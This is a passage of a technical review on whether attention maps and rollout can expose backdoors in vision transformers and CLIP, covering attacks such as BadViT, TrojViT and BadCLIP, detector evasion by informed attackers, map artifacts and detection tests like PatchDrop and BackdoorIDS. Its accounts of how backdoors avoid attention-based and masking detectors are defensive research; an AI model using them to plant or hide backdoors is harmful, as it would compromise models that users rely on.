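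The researchers used this procedure for three attacks on ViT-Base: a patch trigger with mislabelled training images, the hidden-trigger attack, and WaNet's warp. The patch attack succeeded on 69.6% of the triggered images. Each attack was run on ten class pairs, giving 30 backdoored models. If they all started from the same checkpoint, plain rollout produces the same map of an image for all 30 and for the clean model, whatever head fusion and discard ratio the inspector chooses.

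A backdoor like this works only because the clean model already responds to the trigger. The classifier receives only *z*, so the trigger can't change the label without changing *z*. Suppose *z* has two numbers and, in both the clean and backdoored models, is (2, 0) for a picture of a lighter and (2, 1) for the same picture with the trigger. In the clean model, the classifier's weights are (1, 0) for "lighter" and (0, 0) for "bee", so both pictures score 2 for "lighter" and 0 for "bee". If the attacker's training changes the weights for "bee" to (0, 3), the clean picture still scores 0 for "bee", but the triggered one scores 3, more than its 2 for "lighter", and is labeled "bee".

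The same is true of attention. The trigger's pixels change the queries and keys, so attention can differ between the clean and triggered images, but the difference is the same in both models.

TrojViT seems to be a similar case. Huang and colleagues say two other detectors fail on TrojViT because its encoder (the part that computes *z*) is unmodified. They argue that the attack leaves the embeddings of triggered images "indistinguishable" from clean ones. If the encoder is unmodified, that can't be literally true. The classifier receives only the embedding, and the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images, so the classifier must be able to distinguish their embeddings from clean ones.

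It is also unclear whether the attack introduced in *TrojViT* (2022) leaves every attention matrix unchanged. The DetectViT paper's appendix places the backdoor in "the attention-related weights of the classification head", but an ordinary linear classifier has no attention weights. If the attack also alters the last attention layer, the earlier layers' maps would still match the clean model's, but the last layer's map might not.

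CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors that a text encoder computes from the class names, rather than using a fixed classifier. A backdoor can therefore be in the text encoder alone, where the image encoder's attention can't reveal it. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) tested combinations of clean and poisoned encoders for several CLIP backdoors. One of them, BadTextTower, succeeded 99.1% of the time with the poisoned text encoder and 0.1% with a clean one, whether the image encoder was clean or poisoned.

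### Why gradient rollout can still differ

The gradients in gradient rollout pass through the classifier. For the attention matrix *W<sub>h</sub>* of one head, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial W_h}=\sum_k u_{c,k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W_h}$$

With a frozen encoder, the derivatives of *z* are the same in both models, but the weights *u<sub>c</sub>* differ. In the lighter example, the clean model's weights for "bee" are all zero, so its gradient map for "bee" is blank. In the backdoored model, the map shows whatever affects the second number in *z*, the number the trigger raised. This is probably why gradient rollout could locate the hidden trigger on ViT-Base.

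The inspector gets the map for the attacker's class by default on a triggered image, but on a clean image she would have to guess that class from ImageNet's 1,000. Even if she guessed correctly, she would need the clean model's map for comparison, because a map for "bee" on a picture of a lighter may look odd in any model.

An exact match in plain attention helps locate a backdoor. If a suspect model and its clean original agree to the last digit in every head, over a varied set of images, the weights that produce the attention are almost certainly unchanged. Any tampering must then come later, in the last layer's value vectors or MLP, or in the classifier. But an inspector who has the clean original can compare the two models' weights directly, which is quicker and finds every change.

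### One model, two images

The second comparison keeps the model fixed and adds the trigger to the image. Suppose the CLS token attends to only two patches, an object and a corner, and that the weighted sum of their value vectors directly gives the scores for two classes. The trigger is added to the corner patch.

| Image | Weight on object | Weight on corner | Object's value | Corner's value | Class scores |
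|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Triggered | 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0, 20) | (0.9, 2.0) |

Both images have the same attention map, with a bright object and a dim corner. The model predicts the first class for the clean image. On the triggered image, the corner contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 to the second class, and the predicted label changes.

The label flips once the corner's value exceeds 9. In general, if the corner has attention weight *a*, its value must exceed (1 − *a*)/*a*, which is 49 for a weight of 0.02. A dim patch can therefore decide the label, though a dimmer patch needs a larger value.

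Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much these values vary in BERT. They write the output of an attention head as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where *α<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output map. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of *f*(*x*) typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

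The corner's value vector in the example is 20 times as long as the object's, which is more extreme than anything in that head. But no attacker had trained this BERT, and the example puts the whole effect in a single attention step. In a real network, the effect could build up over several layers or arise in the MLPs. He and colleagues found that image-wide triggers in CLIP act mainly in the MLPs.

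In BERT, large attention weights often go with short value vectors. The token that separates two passages receives a lot of attention but contributes little, because its vector is short in the heads that attend to it most. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length is −0.69 for this token and close to zero for ordinary words. A map of the weights alone would therefore overstate the separator's importance.

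Kobayashi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector, *α* *f*(*x*), instead of the weight. In the two-patch example, this would show the trigger, because the corner would rise from 0 to 2.0 and become the brightest patch, while the object stayed at 0.9. However, length does not reflect direction. If the trigger changed the corner's value from (20, 0) to (0, 20), the scores would go from (2.9, 0) to (0.9, 2.0) and the label would flip, but the corner would be at 2.0 in both maps.

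Such differences can take far more forms in a ViT-Base than with two patches. In each layer, each patch has 12 attention weights from the CLS token, one per head, but its value vectors contain 768 numbers in total.

### Do backdoors in real models work this way?

Subramanya and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they designed it to test whether attention makes models more vulnerable to backdoors. They trained backdoors into a standard ViT-Small and into a version that replaced attention with a layer that mixes the patches using weights learned in training. These weights are the same for every image, so a map of them could not change when a trigger appears.

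| Attack | Attack success with attention (%) | Attack success with fixed weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger, mislabelled training images | 69.0 | 54.4 |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2 | 37.4 |
| WaNet | 27.4 | 20.4 |

On average, the attacks kept almost three quarters of their success without any shift in the mixing weights, so a backdoor doesn't need one. The experiment can't show how much a backdoor in an ordinary vision transformer relies on attention shifts, because a backdoor in the network with fixed weights has to work without them. The fixed-weight network is also less accurate on clean images, at 72.7% compared with 78.2%.

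*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned two CLIP image classifiers, one on clean data and one on data with a BadNets trigger, and matched the outputs of individual heads to text descriptions to see what each head represents. When the trigger appeared, the descriptions stayed largely the same in the clean model, but those of some heads in the deeper layers of the backdoored model changed completely. The change must therefore come from the backdoor and not just from the square added to the image. But a head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. An attention map would show only the part of the change that comes from the weights.

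Averaging over heads can also make a backdoored model's attention match that on clean images. In models that answer questions about images, *TCAP* (2026) found that triggers strongly affect a few heads in the deeper layers. Some of these heads shift their attention towards the trigger, while others shift it away from the image and towards the system instructions. If one head's attention to the image rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.1, their average stays at 0.45.

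*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) reports an attack that leaves the attention on triggered images close to normal.

### Does attention explain a prediction at all?

Researchers who study language models have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

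Neither was consistently true. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. For one negative review, the model's attention highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

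Their result is the reverse of the two-patch example, where the weights stay the same and the prediction changes. Both can happen because the output depends on both the weights and the values. If all the values are alike, moving attention from one word to another doesn't change the output. Values in a recurrent network may well be alike, since the network mixes information from the whole text before the attention layer.

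In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the alternative weights were artificial because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding a second one doesn't make the first one false.

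To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy a normal model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This partly worked. On IMDb, one such model was as accurate as the original, with an attention divergence of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. But the resulting attention weights seemed to carry less information about the text. When they were given to a simple network that processes words separately, its F1 score on IMDb was 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the normal model's weights. The gap was similar or larger on two of the other three datasets and absent on the third.

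They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Someone looking for backdoors needs a faithful one. In the two-patch example, the map of the triggered image highlights the object. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show what caused the wrong label.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also points out that if nobody knows the plausible explanations for a dataset, a model with different attention may have found another valid explanation or a misleading one, and the difference alone can't show which. Backdoor experiments largely avoid this problem because the experimenter knows that the trigger caused the label. How easily attention can change while predictions stay the same also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations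 from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's training procedure on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it did not produce different attention on either task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies across eight models that differ only in their random seed. The attention hardly changed on short film-review sentences, but the seed alone could produce quite different attention on hospital records of patients without diabetes. If clean vision transformers vary as much as the models did on those records, a backdoored model's attention can fall within the normal range even though the attack has changed it.

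### Can an informed attacker avoid DetectViT?

Huang and colleagues call DetectViT's two scores "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors" and claim that an attacker can't suppress them without destroying the attack. They tested this with attackers who know about the scores and try to keep them low. The table shows the outcomes for three of their four main attacks. Clean performance is accuracy, except for BadVision, where it is an image caption quality score. The last column is calculated from the detection and success rates.

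| Attack | Score suppressed | Triggered images flagged (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean performance | Successful and not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100 | 100 | 83.04 | 0 |
| BadViT | Similarity | 100 | 99.84 | 81.67 | 0 |
| BadViT | Both | 100 | 100 | 40.66 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | None | 100 | 99.99 | 61.39 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | Similarity | 100 | 99.96 | 61.06 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.32 | 14.93 | 61.42 | 14.6 to 14.9 |
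| BadVision | None | 96 | 99 | 85.40 | 3 to 4 |
| BadVision | Variance | 0 | 35 | 85.20 | 35 |
| BadVision | Both | 0 | 11 | 83.00 | 11 |

Only BadViT fits the claim. DetectViT still flagged every triggered image, and the attempt to suppress both scores halved the model's accuracy, a drop that a user would notice.

BadCLIP's success rate fell from 99.99% to 14.93%, but DetectViT then missed almost every triggered image. BadVision kept a success rate of 35%, with no detections among 100 triggered images, and the captions of clean images were about as good as before. With so few triggered images, the true detection rate could be as high as about 3%. Some of the 35 successes may be spurious, because the attack counts as successful if the caption mentions a plane, and a few of the photographs may contain one.

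An attacker facing DetectViT wants attacks to succeed without being flagged. Suppressing the scores made this more common for both attacks. Per 100 triggered images, unflagged successes rose from none to about 15 for BadCLIP, and from 3 or 4 to 35 for BadVision.

For TrojViT, the results were identical in every setting, because there was nothing in the unmodified encoder for the attacker to suppress.

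The checklist at the end of the paper has a more cautious version of the claim, that evading detection reduces either attack success or model utility. The results support this, but they don't establish that the reduction must be as large as in these tests. The paper reports only one outcome per setting, and the detector's developers played the attacker themselves. Someone with more time might find a better compromise.

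None of the five further attacks in the appendix is designed to suppress the scores. DRUPE comes closest, but Huang and colleagues point out that it lowers the similarity score and raises the variance score, as happened when BadViT and BadCLIP suppressed similarity alone. BadVision is an exception to this pattern, because suppressing the variance score didn't push the similarity score above its threshold.

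The DetectViT paper also concedes that its method can't defend against triggers that are natural features of an unusual kind of image rather than patterns added by the attacker. It cites the attack by Wang and colleagues but does not test DetectViT on it.

### What a match rules out

If attention in every head and layer is the same with and without a known trigger, the trigger doesn't work by drawing attention to itself. This rules out BadViT's mechanism for that trigger, in that model and on those images. The trigger could still act through the value vectors, the MLPs or the classifier, and the model could contain a second backdoor with a different trigger.

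An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison. She usually has only clean images, and Lyu's analysis of text models suggests that even a backdoor that strongly affects attention when triggered may not change it on clean inputs. She should therefore expect normal attention on clean images from a clean model and from many backdoored ones.

A match is less reassuring the more often backdoored models produce one. Suppose that 10% of the checkpoints on a website have a backdoor and that 95% of clean models pass some attention test. If 60% of the backdoored models also pass, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 6.6%. If backdoored models pass as often as clean ones, the probability stays at 10%. When the test compares plain attention with that of the clean original, an attacker can make backdoored models pass that often by training only the final layer.

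## What else can move or distort the map when there is no backdoor?

Attention maps from clean models also have bright spots. Some are a side effect of training large vision transformers, and others come from ordinary features of the photographs, such as a watermark. Rollout also introduces errors that can brighten a harmless patch or hide a trigger.

### Bright patches in the empty background

In many vision transformers, the CLS token attends strongly to a few patches of plain sky or wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied these patches in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), using DINOv2, a family of Meta models trained on unlabelled images. The token vectors at these patches were about ten times as long as the others. In the largest model, they made up 2.37% of all patches. At that rate, a 14 by 14 grid would have four or five of them, about as many as a small square trigger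 overlaps.

The long tokens mostly occur at patches that look almost the same as their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens to find out what the long ones contain.

| Token given to the classifier | Finds the token's position (%) | Classifies ImageNet photographs (%) | Classifies aircraft types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 41.7 | 65.8 | 17.1 |
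| Long patch token | 22.8 | 69.0 | 79.1 |
| CLS token | not tested | 86.0 | 87.3 |

A high-norm token from the background holds little information about its own patch but a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network drops the content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store global information. If so, high attention on a patch of sky doesn't mean that the sky itself matters. The token could even carry information about a trigger elsewhere in the image, in which case a last-layer attention map would highlight the wrong place.

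Not every model has these spots, and size doesn't reliably predict which ones do. Among six sizes of DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest, but they also found them in Base-sized models trained in other ways. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found tokens with unusually long vectors in still smaller models. They also found bright patches in a DINOv2 attention map where the tokens had normal lengths, so an inspector can't identify every such patch by looking for long vectors. They considered the smallest DINOv2 model free of the problem, whereas *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) reports that this model reuses patches too. It is safest to look at the inspected model's own maps of ordinary images.

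### What causes the spots, and can an inspector remove them?

The cause is still disputed. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) attributes it to training on whole-image labels, which lets a network spread information about the object into the many background tokens. It found a bias towards the background from the start of training, while Darcet and colleagues saw long tokens only after a third of training. Both findings can be right, because the 2026 paper measured how similar each patch token is to the CLS token, while Darcet and colleagues measured token length. Larger patches and attention restricted to local windows both reduced the bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

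*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) argues instead that the long tokens store texture and background structure. Part of its evidence comes from captions that a language model wrote for the patches where each feature of these tokens was strongest. But the long tokens sit in the background, so the captions would probably mention background whatever the tokens stored. Darcet and colleagues' classifiers test the tokens' content more directly.

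The usual remedy is to train the model with registers, extra tokens that, like CLS, have no image content. Darcet and colleagues discarded them at the output and found that a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the maps of the largest DINOv2 model. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, also has registers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out that registers relocate the excess attention instead of eliminating it. That is good enough for a heat map, since registers don't appear on its grid.

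Retraining a downloaded checkpoint with registers would replace the model that the inspector wants to examine. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the long tokens to a small set of neurons and removes the tokens without retraining, by editing those neurons' activations while the model runs. This still changes the model slightly, so the inspector should check that a suspicious image gets the same label after the edit.

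A spot of high attention can also be tied to a fixed position in the image. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot whose attention kept concentrating on the same few cells of its camera images. The vision encoder's learned position vector for one of these cells, near the edge of the grid, had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. After the developers added registers and other places for excess attention to go, the attention followed the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

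Such a spot is easy to mistake for a patch trigger, because many attackers also put the trigger in the same place every time. Checking ordinary images can distinguish the two, because only the encoder's spot should appear there.

### Does multiplying many layers blur a small trigger?

Rollout treats each layer as half attention and half residual connection. For a 12-layer model with mean fusion and nothing discarded, multiplying out the product gives

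$$\prod_{l}\tfrac12\,(I+W_l)=\frac{1}{2^{12}}\sum_{S}\;\prod_{l\in S}W_l$$

where *S* runs over all 4,096 ways to choose some of the 12 layers, and each product keeps the layers in order. Along the paths for a given *S*, information moves between tokens in the chosen layers and stays put in the others. Only 13 of the 4,096 choices involve fewer than two layers. Paths with at least two attention steps therefore make up 99.7% of the map, and the average path has six.

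The lowest layer in which a path uses attention determines the patch where the path ends. That layer is layer 1 for half of the total weight, layer 2 for a quarter and layer 3 for an eighth, so the first three layers determine the location of 87.5% of the map's heat. This may be why the first layer's raw attention did almost as well as full rollout in Abnar and Zuidema's grammar test.

Plain rollout should therefore weaken background spots that arise midway through the network, as they do in DINOv2. If a patch attracts attention only from layer 6 onwards, that attention can add at most 1/32 of the map's heat, or about 3%, to the patch. The same limit applies to a trigger that starts attracting attention that late. A spot caused by an unusual position vector can be present from the first layer, so rollout would not necessarily suppress it.

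Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied what happens to the whole matrix when one multiplies many layers. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R)=\frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j\left|R_{ij}-R_{kj}\right|$$

It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have nothing in common. Biccari and colleagues prove that when it is small, every row is close to the average row. The CLS token's map is then almost the same as any other token's map.

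They also prove an upper limit on the coefficient of the product:

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_l\frac{1+\kappa(W_l)}{2}$$

The limit shrinks quickly with depth if the tokens in each layer attend to similar places, but it may not reach zero if some tokens attend to entirely different places. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that deep models lose the differences between rows.

Biccari and colleagues measured the effect in models that predict a person's age from 72 medical variables. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with 11, roughly halving with every added layer. The common row was also fairly flat, since moving about 7% or 8% of its weight would have made it uniform. They averaged the matrices over everyone in the test set before measuring this, which can hide peaks that differ from person to person. They did not test images or models with a CLS token.

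Biccari and colleagues note that the coefficient is zero whether the common row is perfectly flat or has all its weight on one token, so the theorem does not imply that a small region blurs. How visible a trigger is depends on which tokens attend to it.

Suppose a 12-layer ViT-Base has the same attention in every layer. In one version, every token gives 30% of its attention to the trigger's patch and spreads the remaining 70% evenly over all tokens, including that patch. In the other, only the CLS token does this, and every other token spreads all its attention evenly.

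| Tokens that favour the trigger | Trigger's brightness relative to another patch, last-layer map | Trigger's brightness relative to another patch, rollout |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 85 times | 85 times |
| Only the CLS token | 85 times | 1.5 times |

The rows of the rollout matrix are nearly identical in both versions, with a coefficient below 0.006, but the trigger stands out in one version and almost disappears in the other. Rollout can therefore hide a trigger that a simple last-layer map would show clearly.

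It is unclear which version is closer to real backdoors in vision transformers. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all heads converge on a prominent patch trigger, but they measured only the CLS token's attention. In Lyu and colleagues' text models, attention to the trigger averaged over all tokens rose about threefold, which suggests that the effect may not be limited to CLS.

### How faithful is rollout on ordinary images?

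Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, and it gives the same map for every class. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also fails to separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, and can highlight irrelevant tokens as a result. Their alternative works backwards from a class score to calculate each attention weight's relevance, then combines these relevance scores with gradients before merging the layers as rollout does.

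*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared several explanation methods on vision transformers, including a model trained to recognise architectural styles in photographs of Mexican buildings. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed in order of their brightness on the map, and the insertion score is the same area as pixels are added in that order.

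| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Rollout of gradient-weighted attention | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | 0.325 | 0.867 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 |
| Ayyar and colleagues' method | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| Ayyar and colleagues' method with class gradients | 0.282 | 0.878 |

Gradient rollout, which adds class gradients, does modestly better than plain rollout, but deletion scores varied by about 0.15 to 0.18 from image to image. Plain rollout still beat Grad-CAM on the same type of model. Ayyar and colleagues' method keeps the heads separate and retains only unusually high values. It also multiplies heads with the same number across layers, although Abnar and Zuidema had warned against this.

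Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) report a much larger advantage for rollout in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and tested each with the heat map they considered most natural for it. They also tested RISE, which covers parts of the image with 4,000 random masks and records how the output changes. The results below are deletion scores on 198 wafer maps per network, so lower is better.

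| Network and its heat map | Pixels replaced by zero | Pixels replaced by a blur | RISE on the same network, pixels replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Rollout's score in the first column is twice as good as Grad-CAM's, but the two methods were run on different networks. Rollout's lead disappears when a blur replaces the pixels, and RISE easily beats rollout on the same ViT. Jia and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of network, method and way of removing pixels.

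On photographs of industrial products with marked defects, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four maps, at 0.770, but it overlapped most with the defects. Its IoU was 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others. A map that scores badly on deletion can therefore still be the best at locating a defect. Location matters more to someone looking for a trigger, though none of these tests involved a backdoor.

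Jia and colleagues' maps also contain patterns that an inspector could mistake for signs of a backdoor. Rollout repeatedly highlighted the round edge of the wafer, whatever the defect. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM placed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer. Anyone who saw only one of those Grad-CAM maps might suspect a trigger in the corner.

### Watermarks and other accidental triggers

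Suppose most of the horse pictures in a dataset come from one photographer, who prints her name in the bottom corner. A model trained on them may learn to use the name to predict "horse". Its attention map would then be bright at the name, which correctly reflects what the model uses.

Such a shortcut works like a backdoor. Pasting the name onto a picture of a car could change the label to "horse", so a test that pastes suspicious squares onto other images would flag it too. Comparing the map with one from a clean reference model may not distinguish the shortcut from a backdoor either. A reference model trained on the same photographs has probably learned the same shortcut, and the two maps will agree. If its training photographs lacked the watermark, the maps will differ just as they would for a planted trigger.

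The training data may not reveal whether a watermark is accidental or planted, since an attacker can also add a visible mark only to correctly labelled pictures of the target class. The two cases differ in how the mark got there, which no attention map shows. The distinction may matter little to the model's user, because anyone who discovers the watermark can exploit it.

A spurious signal is harder to detect when the user does not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim trained models that demonstrably relied on an artificial signal, such as a tag on the image or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to such a user. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on a signal it did not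 use.

Like a distributed trigger, the blur has no distinct object to point at. A visible tag is easier to see on a map, but the user still has to decide which of several spots shouldn't be there.

Most of the good results for attention maps come from experiments where the experimenter already knew about the trigger. Someone who pasted a square into the corner of an image only has to check whether that corner is bright on the map. Subramanya and colleagues' blocking test is harder because it doesn't use the trigger's position, but it never has to decide whether an image contains a trigger. Their results show that the map can confirm a known trigger and help disable an unknown one, but not that a person looking through a model's maps would discover that it has a backdoor.

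### Controls for reading a map

The most useful control is the attention map of the same image without the trigger. A background spot or watermark that is bright in both maps can't explain the change between them. An inspector without the original image can fill the suspicious region with plausible background and compute the map again, though the fill may itself affect the attention.

High-norm tokens tend to appear on patches that resemble their neighbours, and a plain square several patches wide creates such patches. Pasting one into an image could therefore produce a bright spot even in a clean model, and comparison with a real twin would not rule this out. A harmless decoy square of the same size and in the same place, but with a different pattern, can test for this. If the decoy lights up as much as the suspected trigger, the brightness does not depend on the particular pattern.

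Mapping both images with a clean reference model shows how much of the shift the backdoor adds, and mapping them with a second clean model shows how much variation to expect without an attack. That variation can be considerable. When Biccari and colleagues retrained their models with new random seeds, the rollout rankings of the input variables correlated at only about 0.65 to 0.80.

Rollout maps are worth drawing with several fusion settings, along with the last layer's map, because a trigger hidden in one map can be visible in another. A spot that appears in only one of them may still be real. The inspector should choose the settings in advance and apply them to ordinary images too, since anyone who tries enough settings on one image will eventually find a suspicious patch.

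The last control tests whether the bright region affects the label. If it does, covering it should change the prediction more often than covering random regions of the same size, averaged over many positions and with more than one kind of filling. Random squares alone are a weak baseline because they often land on empty background, while the brightest region of a clean image tends to lie on the object, so some of the comparison squares should cover other parts of the object.

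## Which tests can find a backdoor that the attention map does not show?

An attention map can direct an inspector to part of an image, but it doesn't show whether that part affects the label. To find out, she has to change something and run the model again. Subramanya and colleagues covered the part of the image where the map was brightest, but this works only if that part contains the trigger. In other tests, the choice of what to change doesn't depend on attention, so they can find a backdoor even when the map looks normal. Which tests she can use depends on whether she has a suspicious image, a known trigger or only the model.

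### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues cut a suspicious image into a grid of patches and alter it at random in two ways. PatchDrop removes some of the patches, while PatchShuffle keeps them all but rearranges them. If *F*(*x*) is the label of image *x*, and *R<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the image after the *t*-th alteration, the number of label changes in *T* trials is

$$N(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{F(R_t(x))\neq F(x)\}$$

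The method flags the image if PatchDrop changes its label unusually often or if PatchShuffle changes it unusually rarely.

A patch trigger occupies only a few patches, and when PatchDrop removes them, the model no longer predicts the attacker's label. Clean images are more robust to missing patches. On CIFAR10 and the traffic signs, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly when almost half of the patches were missing. A blended trigger survives when the patches are shuffled because every patch still contains part of it. Shuffling breaks up the object, so many clean images change their label, and an image that keeps its label is suspicious.

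Doan and colleagues set the thresholds with fewer than 1,000 clean images. They flag an image if PatchDrop changes its label more often than it does for 90% of the clean images, or if PatchShuffle changes its label less often than it does for 90% of them. The table shows the results for a ViT with a square trigger (BadNets) and with a reflection blended into the whole image (ReFool).

| Dataset | Square: true positives (%) | Square: false positives (%) | Reflection: true positives (%) | Reflection: false positives (%) |
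|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.08 | 0.52 | 90.00 | 16.80 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.89 | 1.22 | 84.10 | 4.40 |
| TinyImageNet | 95.80 | 35.25 | 90.90 | 12.30 |

Doan and colleagues write that, with the square trigger, the method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on vision transformers, but on TinyImageNet it flagged 35%. If the test images resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, each test should flag at most about 10% of clean images, and the two together at most 20%, so the thresholds don't explain the 35%.

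Detecting a small trigger takes many trials. Suppose PatchDrop removes 6 of 64 patches and the trigger fits inside one of them. Each trial then has a 9% chance of removing the trigger, and 20 trials have a 14% chance of never removing it. If clean images also change their label occasionally, removing the trigger once may not be enough to exceed the threshold.

The method doesn't locate the trigger, but an inspector could record which patches were missing whenever the label changed. If the same few patches are repeatedly missing, she can compare them with the attention map. A bright spot on those patches probably matters, and if the map is dark there, it fails to show something that decides the label. A blended trigger isn't confined to a few patches, so it can't be located this way, but PatchShuffle doesn't require the trigger to have a specific location.

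### Masking an image step by step

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) cover an image one patch at a time and track changes in the encoder's embedding instead of the label. They reason that an active trigger dominates the embedding, so covering other parts of the image hardly changes the embedding. Once the masks cover about half of the trigger, it stops working, and the embedding jumps as the model responds to the object again. The embedding of a clean image should change more gradually.

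The program divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and covers the cells in random order until three quarters are covered. It computes an embedding after each step, nearly 200 in total. The average cosine distance between the first five embeddings measures how much the embedding moves while the trigger is probably still intact. The program multiplies this distance by a scaling factor (50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5) and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters. It flags the image if the embeddings form more than one cluster.

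For example, suppose the first five embeddings are 0.001 apart on average for a triggered image and 0.01 apart for a clean one. The radii are then 0.05 and 0.5, so a jump of 0.3 would split the triggered image's sequence in two but not the clean image's.

| Attack | Encoder | True positives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (white square) | ResNet-18 | 95.78 | 17.38 |
| DRUPE (white square) | ResNet-34 | 82.75 | 19.18 |
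| BadCLIP (optimised square) | ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 |
| BadCLIP (optimised square) | ViT-B/32 | 95.84 | 25.76 |
| BadVision (blended pattern) | ViT-L in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00 | 23.78 |

In the same tests, patch processing caught 82.97% of the BadCLIP images on the ViT but only 41% of the BadVision images, with a false positive rate of about 27% on both. BackdoorIDS missed 109 DRUPE images, but the attack worked on fewer than half of them, which makes the misses less worrying.

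The false positive rates are high for a method that screens every image. Rejecting every flagged image lowers the ViT's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 61.39% to 46.92%. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 cells cut the false positive rate on this model to 6.67%, but it also lowered the true positive rate to 86.4%. Some false alarms may come from how the program counts clusters. DBSCAN gives isolated points a separate label, and the rule as printed counts distinct labels, so a single stray embedding could be enough to flag a clean image.

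A very small trigger could also go undetected. The program leaves a quarter of the cells uncovered, so a trigger that fits inside one cell would stay intact in a quarter of the runs and cause no jump. All the triggers in these tests were larger than a cell. On the BadCLIP ViT, detection also failed when Huang and colleagues compressed the images to a JPEG quality below 40.

They attribute the jump to attention moving from the trigger back to the object, and show example maps. But the method also works on ResNet-18, which has no attention layers, so an embedding can jump without any shift in attention. This makes masking a useful check when a vision transformer's map looks normal. The inspector can also check whether the map was bright at the cell the program covered just before the jump, although that cell may have hidden only the last part of the trigger needed to disable it.

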